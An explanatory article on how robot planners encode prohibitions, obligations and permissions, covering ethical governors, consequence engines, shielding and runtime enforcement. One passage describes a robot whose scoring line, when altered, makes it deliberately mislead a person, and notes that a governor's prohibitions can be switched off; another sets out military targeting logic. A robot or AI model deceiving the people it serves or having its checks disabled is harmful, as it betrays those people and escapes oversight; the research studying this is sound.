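# Planning under moral constraints: how a robot can respect prohibitions and obligations while acting in real time

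## Plans, actions and moral rules

Planning under moral constraints means choosing actions that accomplish a robot's task and comply with rules about what it must and must not do. A planner is the software that chooses these actions. An ordinary planner searches for whatever reaches the goal soonest or uses the fewest resources, and it does not distinguish a short cut through an empty room from one through a room where someone is undressing. The field draws on robotics, automated planning and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) point out in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* that some of its first prototypes concerned lethal military force, and the long-studied rules of war still influence how many researchers frame the subject.

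For example, a robot in a care home might have three requirements: it must bring a resident her medicine by 8:00, it must not enter an occupied bathroom, and it must call for help within 30 seconds of detecting a fall. These requirements usually don't conflict. But on some mornings the resident is in the bathroom at 7:58, and the robot can deliver her medicine on time only by breaking the rule against entering.

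### Deciding at several speeds

The robot makes decisions on very different time scales. It can take a minute to work out the order of the morning's visits, but it must decide in a second or so whether to knock, wait or come back later, and it must react in thousandths of a second to keep steady when a wheel catches on a rug. *Robot System Architectures*, a set of Stanford University course notes, works through the example of an office mail robot, whose job is similar to the care robot's. The mail robot's planning level sets the order of deliveries and the time for recharging. An executive level turns "deliver this package to room 009" into steps (go down the hallway, open the door, announce the delivery) and moves on if nobody collects the package in time. A behavioural level drives the wheels around obstacles and reports back if the door is locked.

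Engineers developed the three-layer design because a simpler one failed. Until the mid-1980s, the standard robot sensed, planned and then acted. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this approach. Planning takes time, and the world may change meanwhile in a way that spoils the plan. And when one step has an unexpected result, the robot carries out the later steps in a situation they do not fit, so a researcher often had to press the emergency stop. In the three-layer design, a *controller* runs feedback loops from sensors to motors and must finish each cycle within a small fixed time. A *sequencer* selects which of the controller's behaviours to run. It may not do anything slow relative to changes in the surroundings, which usually rules out searching through possible futures. A *deliberator* does that search, and the robot may switch behaviours several times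 before the search finishes.

Current robots keep the layers but often use neural networks for them. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives typical rates of 7–10 decisions a second for a planner that interprets images and language, and 120–200 a second for the smaller network that acts on its output. In *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran a slower version on real wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots. Their planner picks a target point about twice a second, a second network draws a path about 30 times a second, and a conventional controller follows the path. One pass of the planner takes 0.7 seconds, and one pass of the path network takes 0.03 seconds. The company Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that its humanoid has a further layer that handles balance and contact a thousand times a second.

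A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about a metre in 0.7 seconds. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) notes that a manoeuvre that was safe when the slow reasoning began may therefore be unsafe when it ends. A permitted manoeuvre may also become prohibited during that time, for example if someone enters a bathroom that was empty when the reasoning began. A fast layer reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. When Wei and colleagues put simulated people on the robot's route, its success rate fell from 64% to 37%.

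This makes it awkward for a designer to decide where to put a rule. If only the deliberator applies the bathroom rule, the controller may swerve through the open door to avoid a trolley. If only the lower layers apply it, the robot will stop at the threshold without having worked out that setting off earlier would have avoided the problem. A common device in the fast layers is the ethical governor, a component between the planner and the motors that can block or replace a proposed action. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which ordinary code lists the legal candidates for the next action, a fast model picks one and attaches a probability, and the robot acts only if that probability clears a threshold.

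### States, policies and rewards

A *state* is a description of everything relevant at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether it holds the medicine, whether someone is in the bathroom and what time it is. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving, knocking, waiting or calling. *Action selection* is choosing the next action from those available now. A *plan* is a sequence of actions worked out before the robot carries it out. A *policy* gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state, including states the robot is meant to avoid. If the plan is "go to the room, hand over the medicine" and the room is empty, the robot has no next step to follow, whereas a policy would include an action for that state.

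To compute a policy, researchers usually model the problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Nashed and colleagues define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a *reward* $R(s,a)$, a number for how good it is to do $a$ in $s$. The best achievable value of a state is then

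$$V^*(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states the action may lead to, then keeps the largest total. The best policy picks the action with that total. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With a fixed end time, $\gamma$ is often 1.

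This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Medicine on time is worth 10 and late medicine 6. At 7:40 the robot can go straight to the resident, who is in her room, or first restock the towels, which earns 1 but only before 7:50. If it restocks the towels first, there is an even chance that she will be in the bathroom until after 8:00. Going straight to her is worth 10. Restocking first is worth 1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 9, provided the robot obeys the bathroom rule. If the robot makes a *myopic* choice, judging only the next action and ignoring what it leads to, it restocks first, because that earns 1 now and setting off down the corridor earns nothing yet. This choice breaks no rule at 7:40. If the resident is then in the bathroom, the robot can still obey the rules by waiting at the door, but the medicine will be late.

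Two assumptions of the MDP matter for moral rules. The first is that the robot can observe the state directly, whereas a real robot infers from a closed door and some noise that the bathroom is occupied. Other models replace the known state with a belief about it. The second is that the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, not on how the robot got there. A rule about the past or a deadline therefore works only if the designer includes the relevant history in the state, for instance as the number of seconds since the robot detected a fall.

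### Prohibitions, obligations and permissions

A *prohibition* forbids an action or outcome. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents one as a set of actions and a forbidden result. The robot breaks the rule when it takes one of those actions and the result follows. In the rule "never *enter* an occupied bathroom", the action is driving forward and the result is being inside while someone is there. If a resident walks in when the robot is already inside, the robot has not broken this rule, because it did not enter an occupied bathroom. It would, however, break the rule "never *be* in an occupied bathroom", even without having moved.

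An *obligation* requires something to be done or brought about, often by a deadline. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021), which deals with business processes, builds an obligation from a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. In the fall rule, the trigger is a detected fall, the requirement is that the robot has called for help, and the deadline is reached after 30 seconds. The robot satisfies the obligation if, after every trigger, the requirement becomes true before the deadline.

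The rule that a robot must make a call within 30 seconds of a fall is not equivalent to a ban on doing nothing, because a robot that spends those 30 seconds straightening chairs has done something and still broken the rule. The rule can, however, be restated in logic as a prohibition on letting 30 seconds pass after a fall without a call. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) describes the usual equivalence behind this restatement, on which forbidding something is the same as requiring its opposite. The paper also separates duties whose content must hold at every instant while they are in force, the natural form for a prohibition, from duties whose content must hold at least once. The fall rule is of the second kind, and its restatement as a prohibition applies to the whole 30 seconds, not to any single action within them.

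Suppose a robot has 30 seconds to place a call, and placing it takes five seconds. At second 3, waiting one more second breaks no rule, and the same is true at second 20. From second 26 on, the robot can no longer meet the deadline, but it will not have broken the rule until second 30. A check that only tests whether each proposed action violates a rule will therefore approve every step leading to the failure. To meet an obligation like this, the robot needs a clock, some look-ahead, and a component that proposes the call, because a filter can only reject actions that have already been proposed.

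A *permission* states that an action is allowed. In the simplest systems it adds nothing, because anything not forbidden is already allowed. Permissions are useful as exceptions to prohibitions. In Governatori's invented privacy law, collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court orders it, and the order makes an exception to the ban without repealing it. The care robot needs permissions of this kind (it may enter if the person inside asks it to), and SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural, consist of a default response with such "unless" clauses. A permission to enter leaves the robot free to stay outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* uses the word "omissible" for what one may leave undone, and notes that writers widely ignore it.

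### Constraint, goal or cost

A designer can put a written rule into a planner in three ways, and the choice strongly affects how the robot behaves.

As a *constraint*, the rule excludes every plan or policy that breaks it, however well that plan would do on the task. This is the strict sense of "moral constraint". If the model of the world is right, the robot never breaks the rule, but it may have no permitted plan. At 7:58, with the resident in the bathroom, no permitted plan delivers the medicine by 8:00, so if the deadline is also a constraint, the planner returns no plan. The designer then has to supply a *fallback action*, such as waiting at the door and alerting a nurse. If the robot instead delivers late, it scores 6, whereas breaking the rule would have scored 10. Researchers call this loss, the difference in score between the best policy and the best permitted one, the price of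 morality. Planning from 7:40 reduces the loss from 4 to 1, because a robot free to enter the bathroom would do the towels and still deliver on time, scoring 11, while the best permitted policy scores 10.

When the rule is a *goal*, the planner looks for actions that make it true. This suits obligations such as calling for help, but it works badly for prohibitions. "Bathroom not entered" is already true before the robot moves, so a goal that has to hold only once is met at the start and doesn't stop the robot from entering later. Making the rule a goal also doesn't guarantee that it takes priority over other goals. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) presents a planning model in which a plan counts as a solution if it achieves at least one of several goals. Under that model, a robot with the goals "medicine delivered"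 and "help called" could deliver the medicine, ignore the fall, and have a valid plan.

A rule treated as a *cost* is a penalty that the planner subtracts from the plan's value. This permits a *priced violation*, in which the robot breaks the rule if the task gains enough. Shams and colleagues use this method and defend it. They write that hard constraints guarantee compliance, but that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a rule that would prevent it from achieving an important goal or following a more important rule. In their example of an earthquake response, running a hospital is worth 25 and requires a water supply. Once someone detects poison in the water, the agent is obliged to stop distributing it for a while and incurs a penalty of 10 if it doesn't. If keeping the water on were the only way to run the hospital, that plan would come out 15 ahead. Presumably nobody would want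 that plan. The fault lies in the numbers, but the method relies on someone setting them correctly.

Penalties are also fragile. If entering the bathroom carries a penalty of 5, the robot waits at 7:58, because entering is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and waiting is worth 6. If the manager then responds to complaints about late medicine by raising the value of punctual delivery to 20, the robot goes in. The bathroom rule has stopped working even though nobody changed it, and people may not notice. A very large penalty prevents this, but it also makes the robot avoid bathrooms that are almost certainly empty. At a penalty of 1,000, even a 1% chance that someone is behind a half-open door gives an expected penalty of 10.

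Still, not every rule should be treated as a constraint that no plan may violate. Governatori observes that people can break laws, unlike other constraints, without the system falling apart, and that a law may specify what must happen after a violation. A planner that excludes every violation has no plan for what to do if one happens anyway.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. An *implicit* agent is safe by design, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals or an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An *explicit* agent applies general principles to particular cases and works out a reasonable answer when they conflict. A care robot is implicit if it physically cannot open an occupied bathroom, and explicit if it reasons about whether a thud behind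 the door changes what it ought to do. The border is disputed. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, call an agent implicit if it is unable to violate what is expected of it, and they count a vehicle with an ethical governor as implicit. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), calls his own robot explicit because it simulates the consequences of each possible next action before choosing, although its harm-minimising rules are hard-coded. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably class it as implicit, since they deny that calculating the best outcome from given utilities is ethical reasoning. The border matters to them because it affects liability. An implicit agent that breaks its rule is a defective product, and ordinary product law applies, whereas a breach by an explicit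 agent does not by itself show a defect.

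## Prohibitions and the check before each action

A designer who wants the care robot to stay out of an occupied bathroom can write the prohibition in three ways. The first forbids a kind of action in certain circumstances, such as driving through the door while someone is inside. The second forbids any action that would lead to a certain result, such as a frightened or injured resident. The third forbids going anywhere from which it may become impossible to keep the rules.

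These versions need different software. To apply a ban on a kind of action, the robot needs an accurate description of its current situation. For a ban on a result, it must also predict what each possible action would cause. For a ban on dead ends, a computer has to work through every situation the robot could reach, usually before the robot starts work.

### Forbidding kinds of action

The ethical governor began as a design for armed aircraft. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009 with US Army funding, and took the name from the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor controls only the aircraft's use of lethal force. When an ordinary controller proposes an attack, the governor allows it, changes how the aircraft carries it out, or blocks it.

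The check begins with the perception system, which assigns each relevant object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score. The score is compared with a threshold fixed before the mission. Software then turns the sensor data, the mission data and the proposed action into short logical statements, for example that the target is "discriminated" (identified with enough certainty), inside the permitted zone, or close to a hospital. The governor rebuilds this list of statements every time the controller proposes an action.

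Each rule is a record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, an on/off switch, a description for human readers, and a logical condition. For example, the rule protecting cultural property is a prohibition from the laws of war, and its condition is that the target is discriminated and is near a cultural landmark. A permanent store holds the laws of war, and the design requires two-key permission to change them. A temporary store holds the mission's rules of engagement.

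The governor tests the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if the condition of any active prohibition is true. If none is true, it still blocks the attack unless at least one obligation to attack applies. "Obligation" is a slightly misleading word here, because the rule gives permission to attack.

If the attack passes both tests, the governor estimates the damage. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for the release position with the least damage and the fewest casualties, skipping any position that would break a prohibition. A table sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If even the best position exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no combination of weapon and position passes, it blocks the attack.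 The weapons differ widely in effectiveness and in risk to civilians. In the prototype's hypothetical figures for an attack on a small convoy, a 500-pound guided bomb has a 90% chance of success and a civilian casualty radius of 2,000 feet, while a chain gun has a 2% chance of success and a radius of one foot.

Unlike the prohibitions, this last stage weighs harm against military gain. The ban on hitting a hospital is a constraint that no military gain can lift. The governor also counts harm to bystanders not covered by such a ban as a violation, but it permits more of this harm when the target is more important.

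Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulator with an uncrewed aircraft whose controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. In the first scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the rule responsible to the planning system, so that it or a human commander could look for an alternative. In the second scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. No rule prohibited the attack itself, and one required the aircraft to engage convoys. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and selected one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

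These demonstrations show that the logic runs as its designers intended, but not how often it would give the right answer in the field, because the simulator supplied the identifications. The designers themselves call accurate identification of targets a major assumption. The aircraft holds fire if it is not certain enough about the target, but if its map omits the cemetery, the prohibition's condition, "near a cultural landmark", stays false and the attack can go ahead. The bathroom rule has the same weakness when a sensor misses the person inside. A designer can reverse the default by requiring positive evidence that the room is empty, though the robot will then spend more time waiting outside empty rooms.

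### Forbidding outcomes

A ban on a kind of action can also block the one action that would help. A robot that must never bump into a resident cannot bump into her to keep her from falling down the stairs. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead judged actions by their predicted results. Alongside its normal controller, their robot runs a simulation of itself and its surroundings, called a consequence engine. The engine reads the current positions of everyone nearby, simulates each candidate action, and scores the danger of the result to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). After simulating every action, it passes the results to the controller, which selects one.

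Their illustration has a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person before she reaches the hole |
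| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here that is the collision, which has a danger score of 4, against 10 for the other actions. An ethical governor with a flat ban on collisions would have left the robot with only those three other actions, all ending with the person in the hole. The consequence engine has no absolute prohibitions, so if every action harms someone, the robot takes the least harmful one.

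The team tested the idea on e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. One e-puck had the consequence engine. Another stood in for a human and avoided obstacles but had no information about the hole. An overhead tracking system supplied all the positions, and a separate laptop ran the simulations. The laptop could simulate about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine refreshed every half second, which gave it 300 seconds of simulated time per cycle. This was enough to test about 30 candidate actions with a look-ahead of 10 seconds each. The time available therefore limits both how far ahead the robot can look and how many actions it can compare.

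In the first trial the robot was alone, and it reached its goal without entering the hole in every run. The second trial added one stand-in heading straight for the hole. The robot left its route and came close enough to trigger the stand-in's obstacle avoidance, which turned the stand-in away. This worked in every run. The third trial had two stand-ins at equal distances from the hole. Winfield reports on his blog that in 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times.

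In those 14 runs the robot usually had time to save one stand-in, but it set off towards one, turned round when its next simulation favoured the other, and reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering, though he adds in reply to a reader that a robot has no "mind" to make up. When the robot did save one, it was often because small chance differences in starting time and position broke the tie. The team chose not to program a tie-break because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

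But the dithering is also an engineering problem. The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of what it was doing. This helps when the simulation is slightly wrong, because each refresh corrects the error, but it also means that the robot never commits to a rescue. The engine compares only single next moves, so it can't represent a plan such as "go to the nearer one, then try for the other". A simple rule to finish what it had started would probably have saved at least one stand-in in most of the failed runs, even without settling which one it should save.

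Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. They put the simulation in a separate "ethical layer" that checks behaviour before the robot carries it out, partly so that engineers could examine it separately from the rest of the controller. Their arena had two tables, A and B, and the experimenters could designate either as dangerous. The layer predicted which table the stand-in was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then evaluated up to five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points on the stand-in's predicted path, leaving out any point the robot could not reach before the stand-in.

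The rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. There were four experiments, all with the same code:

1. The robot had a dangerous table as its goal, and nobody gave it an order. It went to the safe table.
2. The stand-in ordered it to go to the dangerous table. It obeyed.
3. The stand-in walked towards the dangerous table. The robot blocked its way, although this brought the robot itself close to the danger.
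4. The stand-in ordered the robot to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot ignored the order, blocked the way, and afterwards carried out the order.

The robot's top speed was about 8 cm a second and the stand-in's was about 3, a large advantage that the robot would not have over most people.

The scoring deserves a closer look, because this is where the layer represents the order of the laws. If someone ends up $d$ metres from the danger, their safety is

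$$I(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}},$$

which is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. Write $I_h$ for the stand-in's safety, $I_r$ for the robot's, and $c$ for obedience (1 if the robot follows an order, −1 if it disregards one, 0 if there is none). The score of an action is then

$$D=\begin{cases} I_h & \text{if } I_h\le 0.75,\\ I_r+0.75\,c & \text{if } I_h>0.75.\end{cases}$$

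In the fourth experiment, blocking the stand-in from a safe distance scores about 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is higher than the 0.08 for obeying the order while the stand-in reaches the danger. But suppose the robot can only block the way by standing 30 cm from the danger. Its own safety is then 0.62, so blocking scores 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13, which is lower than the score for obeying. Under this formula, an order and a risk to the robot can together outweigh a human life, which Asimov's ordering forbids. None of the four experiments tested that combination. This is the problem of fragile penalties again, since the numbers reproduce the intended priorities in the cases that someone checked but not in this one.

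The scoring line is also easy to change on purpose. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes three versions of a robot assistant that differed by a single line of code. The assistant, a NAO robot, helped another NAO play a version of the shell game in which the player had to guess which of two places on the floor was correct. Only the assistant had information about the correct place, and it could point to either place, go to either, or do nothing. When each action was scored by the predicted result for the player, the assistant waved its arms to correct a player who was going the wrong way. When the score was the predicted result for the assistant itself, it went to the winning place and ignored the player. When the player's score was multiplied by −1, the assistant pointed to the losing place if the player was heading for the right one, and did nothing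 if the player was already going the wrong way.

Someone with access to an ethical governor could sabotage it just as easily by switching off its prohibitions. That would leave the robot unchecked, but it would not cause the robot to use a forecast of people's behaviour to make them lose. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots verify their rules with a secure server, but they doubt that this would stop a determined designer and conclude that prevention is a matter for law.

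Even without tampering, forecasts of behaviour are the weakest part of the method. The e-puck's engine assumed that the stand-in would continue in a straight line at its current speed. The NAO's layer assumed that a person walks straight to one of two known places and stops when a robot comes within half a metre. These assumptions were close to true because the experimenters had programmed the stand-ins to behave that way.

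*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge et al., 2017), a student project at the University of Bergen, simulated a robot and a human on a grid with patches of lava. The robot had no information about where the human was going, so it relied on which way the human was facing and how close the lava was. It intercepted a human whose route passed near the lava but never crossed it. The students also point out that it could miss someone who zigzagged into the lava without facing it beforehand. In a care home, a robot with the same false alarms would repeatedly get in the way of people who can walk past a staircase safely.

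### Proposing actions as well as rejecting them

A layer that only checks proposals can't rescue anyone unless the controller proposes a rescue. In the e-puck trials, the controller avoided this problem by proposing a grid of 30 points around the hole and the goal, which would be impractical in a building with many rooms and many things to do in them. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the NAO paper, outlines a feedback loop in which, if every proposal is unacceptable, the layer uses what went wrong in the simulation to generate new ones. If opening a door would hit someone, for instance, the layer might suggest warning them first.

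Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a working planner of this sort, again with two NAOs. The normal controller proposes tasks, and the layer simulates each one. If every task leaves the human stand-in too close to danger, the layer triggers the planner. The planner proposes three positions on the stand-in's predicted path: the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and two more at equal intervals further along. The layer simulates these too and compares all the candidates.

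Bremner and colleagues also replaced the single score with a fixed order of comparisons, because a formula is hard for people to follow and hard to verify. The layer first compares how close each task leaves the person to danger. It moves on only if two tasks are equivalent in that respect, for example because both leave the person far enough away. It then compares how well they carry out an order, and after that how close they bring the robot to danger. The fixed order also removes the trade-off described above, since disobedience or risk to the robot can no longer outweigh keeping the person out of danger.

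Bremner and colleagues repeated the four NAO experiments and added a fifth, reporting one representative run of each. In the rescue experiment the layer had five candidates, the two tables and the three interception points. Three left the stand-in too close to danger, and the layer chose whichever of the other two kept the robot further from danger. The simulated walking times were wrong, so the robot arrived from the side instead of waiting on the path, but it still stopped the stand-in. For the fifth experiment, they added a lower-priority rule that favours places where the robot will have longer to wait, which is a practical way to allow for an inaccurate forecast. The robot then chose the later point and was standing on the path when the stand-in arrived.

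The fixed order also made a formal proof possible. Bremner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that tries every possible combination of inputs, to confirm that the decision module always respects the order of the laws. Each proof took under a minute with two tasks to compare. With three, they gave up on the first attempt after a week, then succeeded in 64 to 76 hours per law by assuming that the comparisons are consistent (if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3). The proof covers the choice among tasks but takes the simulator's forecasts as given, so the robot can still choose the wrong task if the simulator mispredicts which way the person will turn.

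The planner can only suggest standing in someone's way, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't generalise well. A planner for a care robot would need to suggest calling out, switching on a light or fetching a nurse.

### Forbidding dead ends

All of these checks are more or less short-sighted. The ethical governor evaluates the proposed action against the present situation. The consequence engine predicts 10 seconds ahead, but only the result of one action. A robot can pass such a check at every step and still end up in a situation where no action is permitted.

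Suppose a care robot collects linen from a store beyond a treatment room. To reach the room from the hallway, it must go through a narrow passage, which takes two moves. The robot must not stop in the passage, because it is a fire escape route. The robot must not reverse there either, because it has no rear sensors. It also must not enter the treatment room while a patient is inside, and patients can arrive through another door at any moment.

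While the room is empty, the robot moves into the first half of the passage and then into the second, and neither move breaks a rule. Then a patient walks in, and the robot is prohibited from going forward, staying where it is or going back. An ethical governor would have approved both moves and would now reject every available action. Waiting as a fallback doesn't solve this, because it is also a violation.

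*Shielding* prevents this by working backwards from the violations. Engineers describe the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings, in which the surroundings may do anything the model allows. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) defines the *winning region* of such a game as the set of states from which the robot has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the other player does. To compute it, let $W_0$ be all the states in which the robot hasn't yet broken a rule, and then repeat

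$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ leads to a state in } W_k \text{ for every possible response}\,\}$$

until nothing changes. A forbidden action counts as leading outside $W_0$.

For the linen run, a state consists of the robot's position and whether the treatment room is occupied. The first pass removes the state in which the robot is in the second half of the passage and the room is occupied, because every action there is forbidden. The second pass removes both states with the robot in the first half, because the only permitted action there is to continue, and a patient may be in the room by the time the robot reaches the second half. The third pass removes nothing, because a robot in the hallway can always wait.

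| Robot's position | Room empty | Room occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Winning: it can wait | Winning: it can wait |
| First half of passage | Losing | Losing |
| Second half of passage | Winning: it can enter at once | Losing: every action is forbidden |

A *shield* is a component that blocks every action that might take the robot out of the winning region. In this example it blocks the move from the hallway into the passage, two moves before anything would have gone wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error. The shield can either restrict the actions the software may choose from or correct its choice afterwards. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that the guarantee covers the training period as well as the finished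 policy, which matters if the robot will learn among people. The usual shield, as described in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), allows any action that belongs to some winning strategy, so the planner still chooses among the safe actions. A related device, the normative supervisor, holds a learned policy to a set of written norms.

Shielding can handle some obligations too. Under the fall rule, the robot has 30 seconds to place a call that takes five. If the state includes the time since the fall, every state after second 25 without a call under way is losing. At second 25 the shield therefore blocks waiting, straightening chairs and everything else except calling. The shield only vetoes actions, so calling must already be on the list of available actions.

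The drawback in the linen example is that the robot never gets its linen. The calculation treats patients as opponents who will walk in at the worst moment, because the model doesn't rule this out. A designer can add information, for example that no patients have appointments between 12:00 and 12:30, and the shield will then let the robot go at noon. But the guarantee now depends on the appointment book. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* counts it as a win for the robot when the surroundings do something the model excludes, on the grounds that the robot only has to work properly in surroundings that fit the model. If a patient turns up at 12:10, the robot is stuck in the passage even though the guarantee still holds.

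Later work relaxes several of the assumptions, though usually with some drawback. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* drops the assumption that the robot has up-to-date information. In the linen example, if the sensor in the treatment room reports one move late, a reading of "empty" may already be out of date when the robot is in the second half of the passage, so that state is no longer winning either. Robots that plan on images 0.7 seconds old have this problem constantly.

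Another assumption is that the designers can write down how the surroundings behave. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) deals with cases where they can't. Its shield still comes from solving a game on a model of the surroundings, so the protection depends on how accurate that model is.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) drops the requirement that the robot be safe against every possible response. Its shield calculates how likely each action is to keep the robot within the rules, and blocks any that fall too far short of the safest one available. Strictness is set between 0 and 1. At 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest actions. It never blocks the safest action, so the robot always has something to do, even when it is in the second half of the passage and a patient is in the room. This also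 means the shield will allow a bad action when the alternatives are worse. A classical shield cannot approve any action in that position, because no strategy can guarantee safety from a losing state.

The size of the model is a further difficulty. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, the computation needed to build and solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states, and each thing the model tracks multiplies that number. Ten residents who may each be in any of 20 rooms give $20^{10}$ combinations, about ten trillion, before the model includes the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* reduces the computation by calculating the risk from each moving agent separately and combining the results. It also skips positions in which an agent is too far away for the shield to block anything.

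The way shields are built has changed little. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a new definition of a correct shield, but still builds it from the most permissive winning strategy, as the original work did. A care home could probably use such a shield now for a few rules about doors, passages and deadlines, where the states are easy to list. It is much harder to see how to build one for "do not frighten the residents", because someone would first have to specify which states violate the rule.

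## Obligations that require the robot to act

A shield can block every action except calling for help after a fall, but it can't make the call itself. Research on computer security explains this limit. Security engineers use monitors, programs that watch another program and intervene before it breaks a rule. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) recounts an earlier result that a monitor whose only power is to abort the program can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every breach happens by some definite point, after which nothing can put it right. "Never enter an occupied bathroom" is an example, and so is "call within 30 seconds of a fall", because a call at second 31 doesn't undo the breach. Aborting still isn't enough to enforce the fall rule on a robot, because the 30 seconds keep running after the robot is switched off, whereas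 aborting a program ends the sequence of events that the rule covers.

Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether the monitor can block them, add them, do both, or only observe them. A monitor can only observe the passing of time, so to enforce a deadline it must be able to add the required action. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that can do this. It can suppress or delay an event, and if the system fails to produce a required event, it can insert one just before the next clock tick. Under the fall rule, such an enforcer would start the call itself at second 25. It can't take back an event it has released, so a false alarm would still send the nurse.

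A monitor can fulfil a duty by inserting an action when a single ready-made action is enough and the monitor is able to perform it. Khoury and Hallé class sending an email as an action that a monitor can block but not insert. Similarly, an ethical governor with no access to the robot's phone cannot insert a call. Many duties also require more than one action. To pull someone out of a river, the robot has to plan a series of actions, so its planner must be given the duty as a goal.

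### Achievement and maintenance duties

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, gives exact conditions for breaking a duty. Suppose a duty with content $o$ is in force from step $n$ to step $m$, and let $S_k$ be the set of facts that are true after step $k$. An *achievement* duty requires $o$ to be true at least once in that period, so the robot breaks it if

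$$o\notin S_k\ \text{ for every } k \text{ with } n\le k\le m.$$

A *maintenance* duty requires $o$ to be true throughout, so the robot breaks it if

$$o\notin S_k\ \text{ for at least one } k \text{ with } n\le k\le m.$$

Calling for help after a fall is an achievement duty, and staying out of an occupied bathroom is a maintenance duty.

Two further details affect what the robot does. In Governatori's terms, an achievement duty is *preemptive* if the robot can fulfil it before it comes into force. The fall duty is not preemptive, because a call about a broken lamp a minute before the fall doesn't count. The medicine duty should be. If a nurse has already handed over the dose at 7:30 and the robot's duty starts at 7:40, a robot with the non-preemptive version would deliver a second dose. A duty is *perdurant* if it stays in force after the robot has missed the deadline. Governatori's example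 is an Australian telecoms code that gives suppliers two working days to acknowledge an emailed complaint. A supplier that misses the deadline is in breach and must still acknowledge the complaint. The fall duty should clearly be perdurant, since the resident still needs help at second 31. (Penalties and other new duties that a breach creates are a separate matter.)

Overlapping deadlines can be hard to represent. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines an obligation partly by the absence of any new violation before its deadline, so its logic can't represent two obligations with different deadlines at once. If two residents fall ten seconds apart, the robot needs to track both deadlines. A designer using a definition like this would need a workaround, perhaps giving each fall its own copy of the rule.

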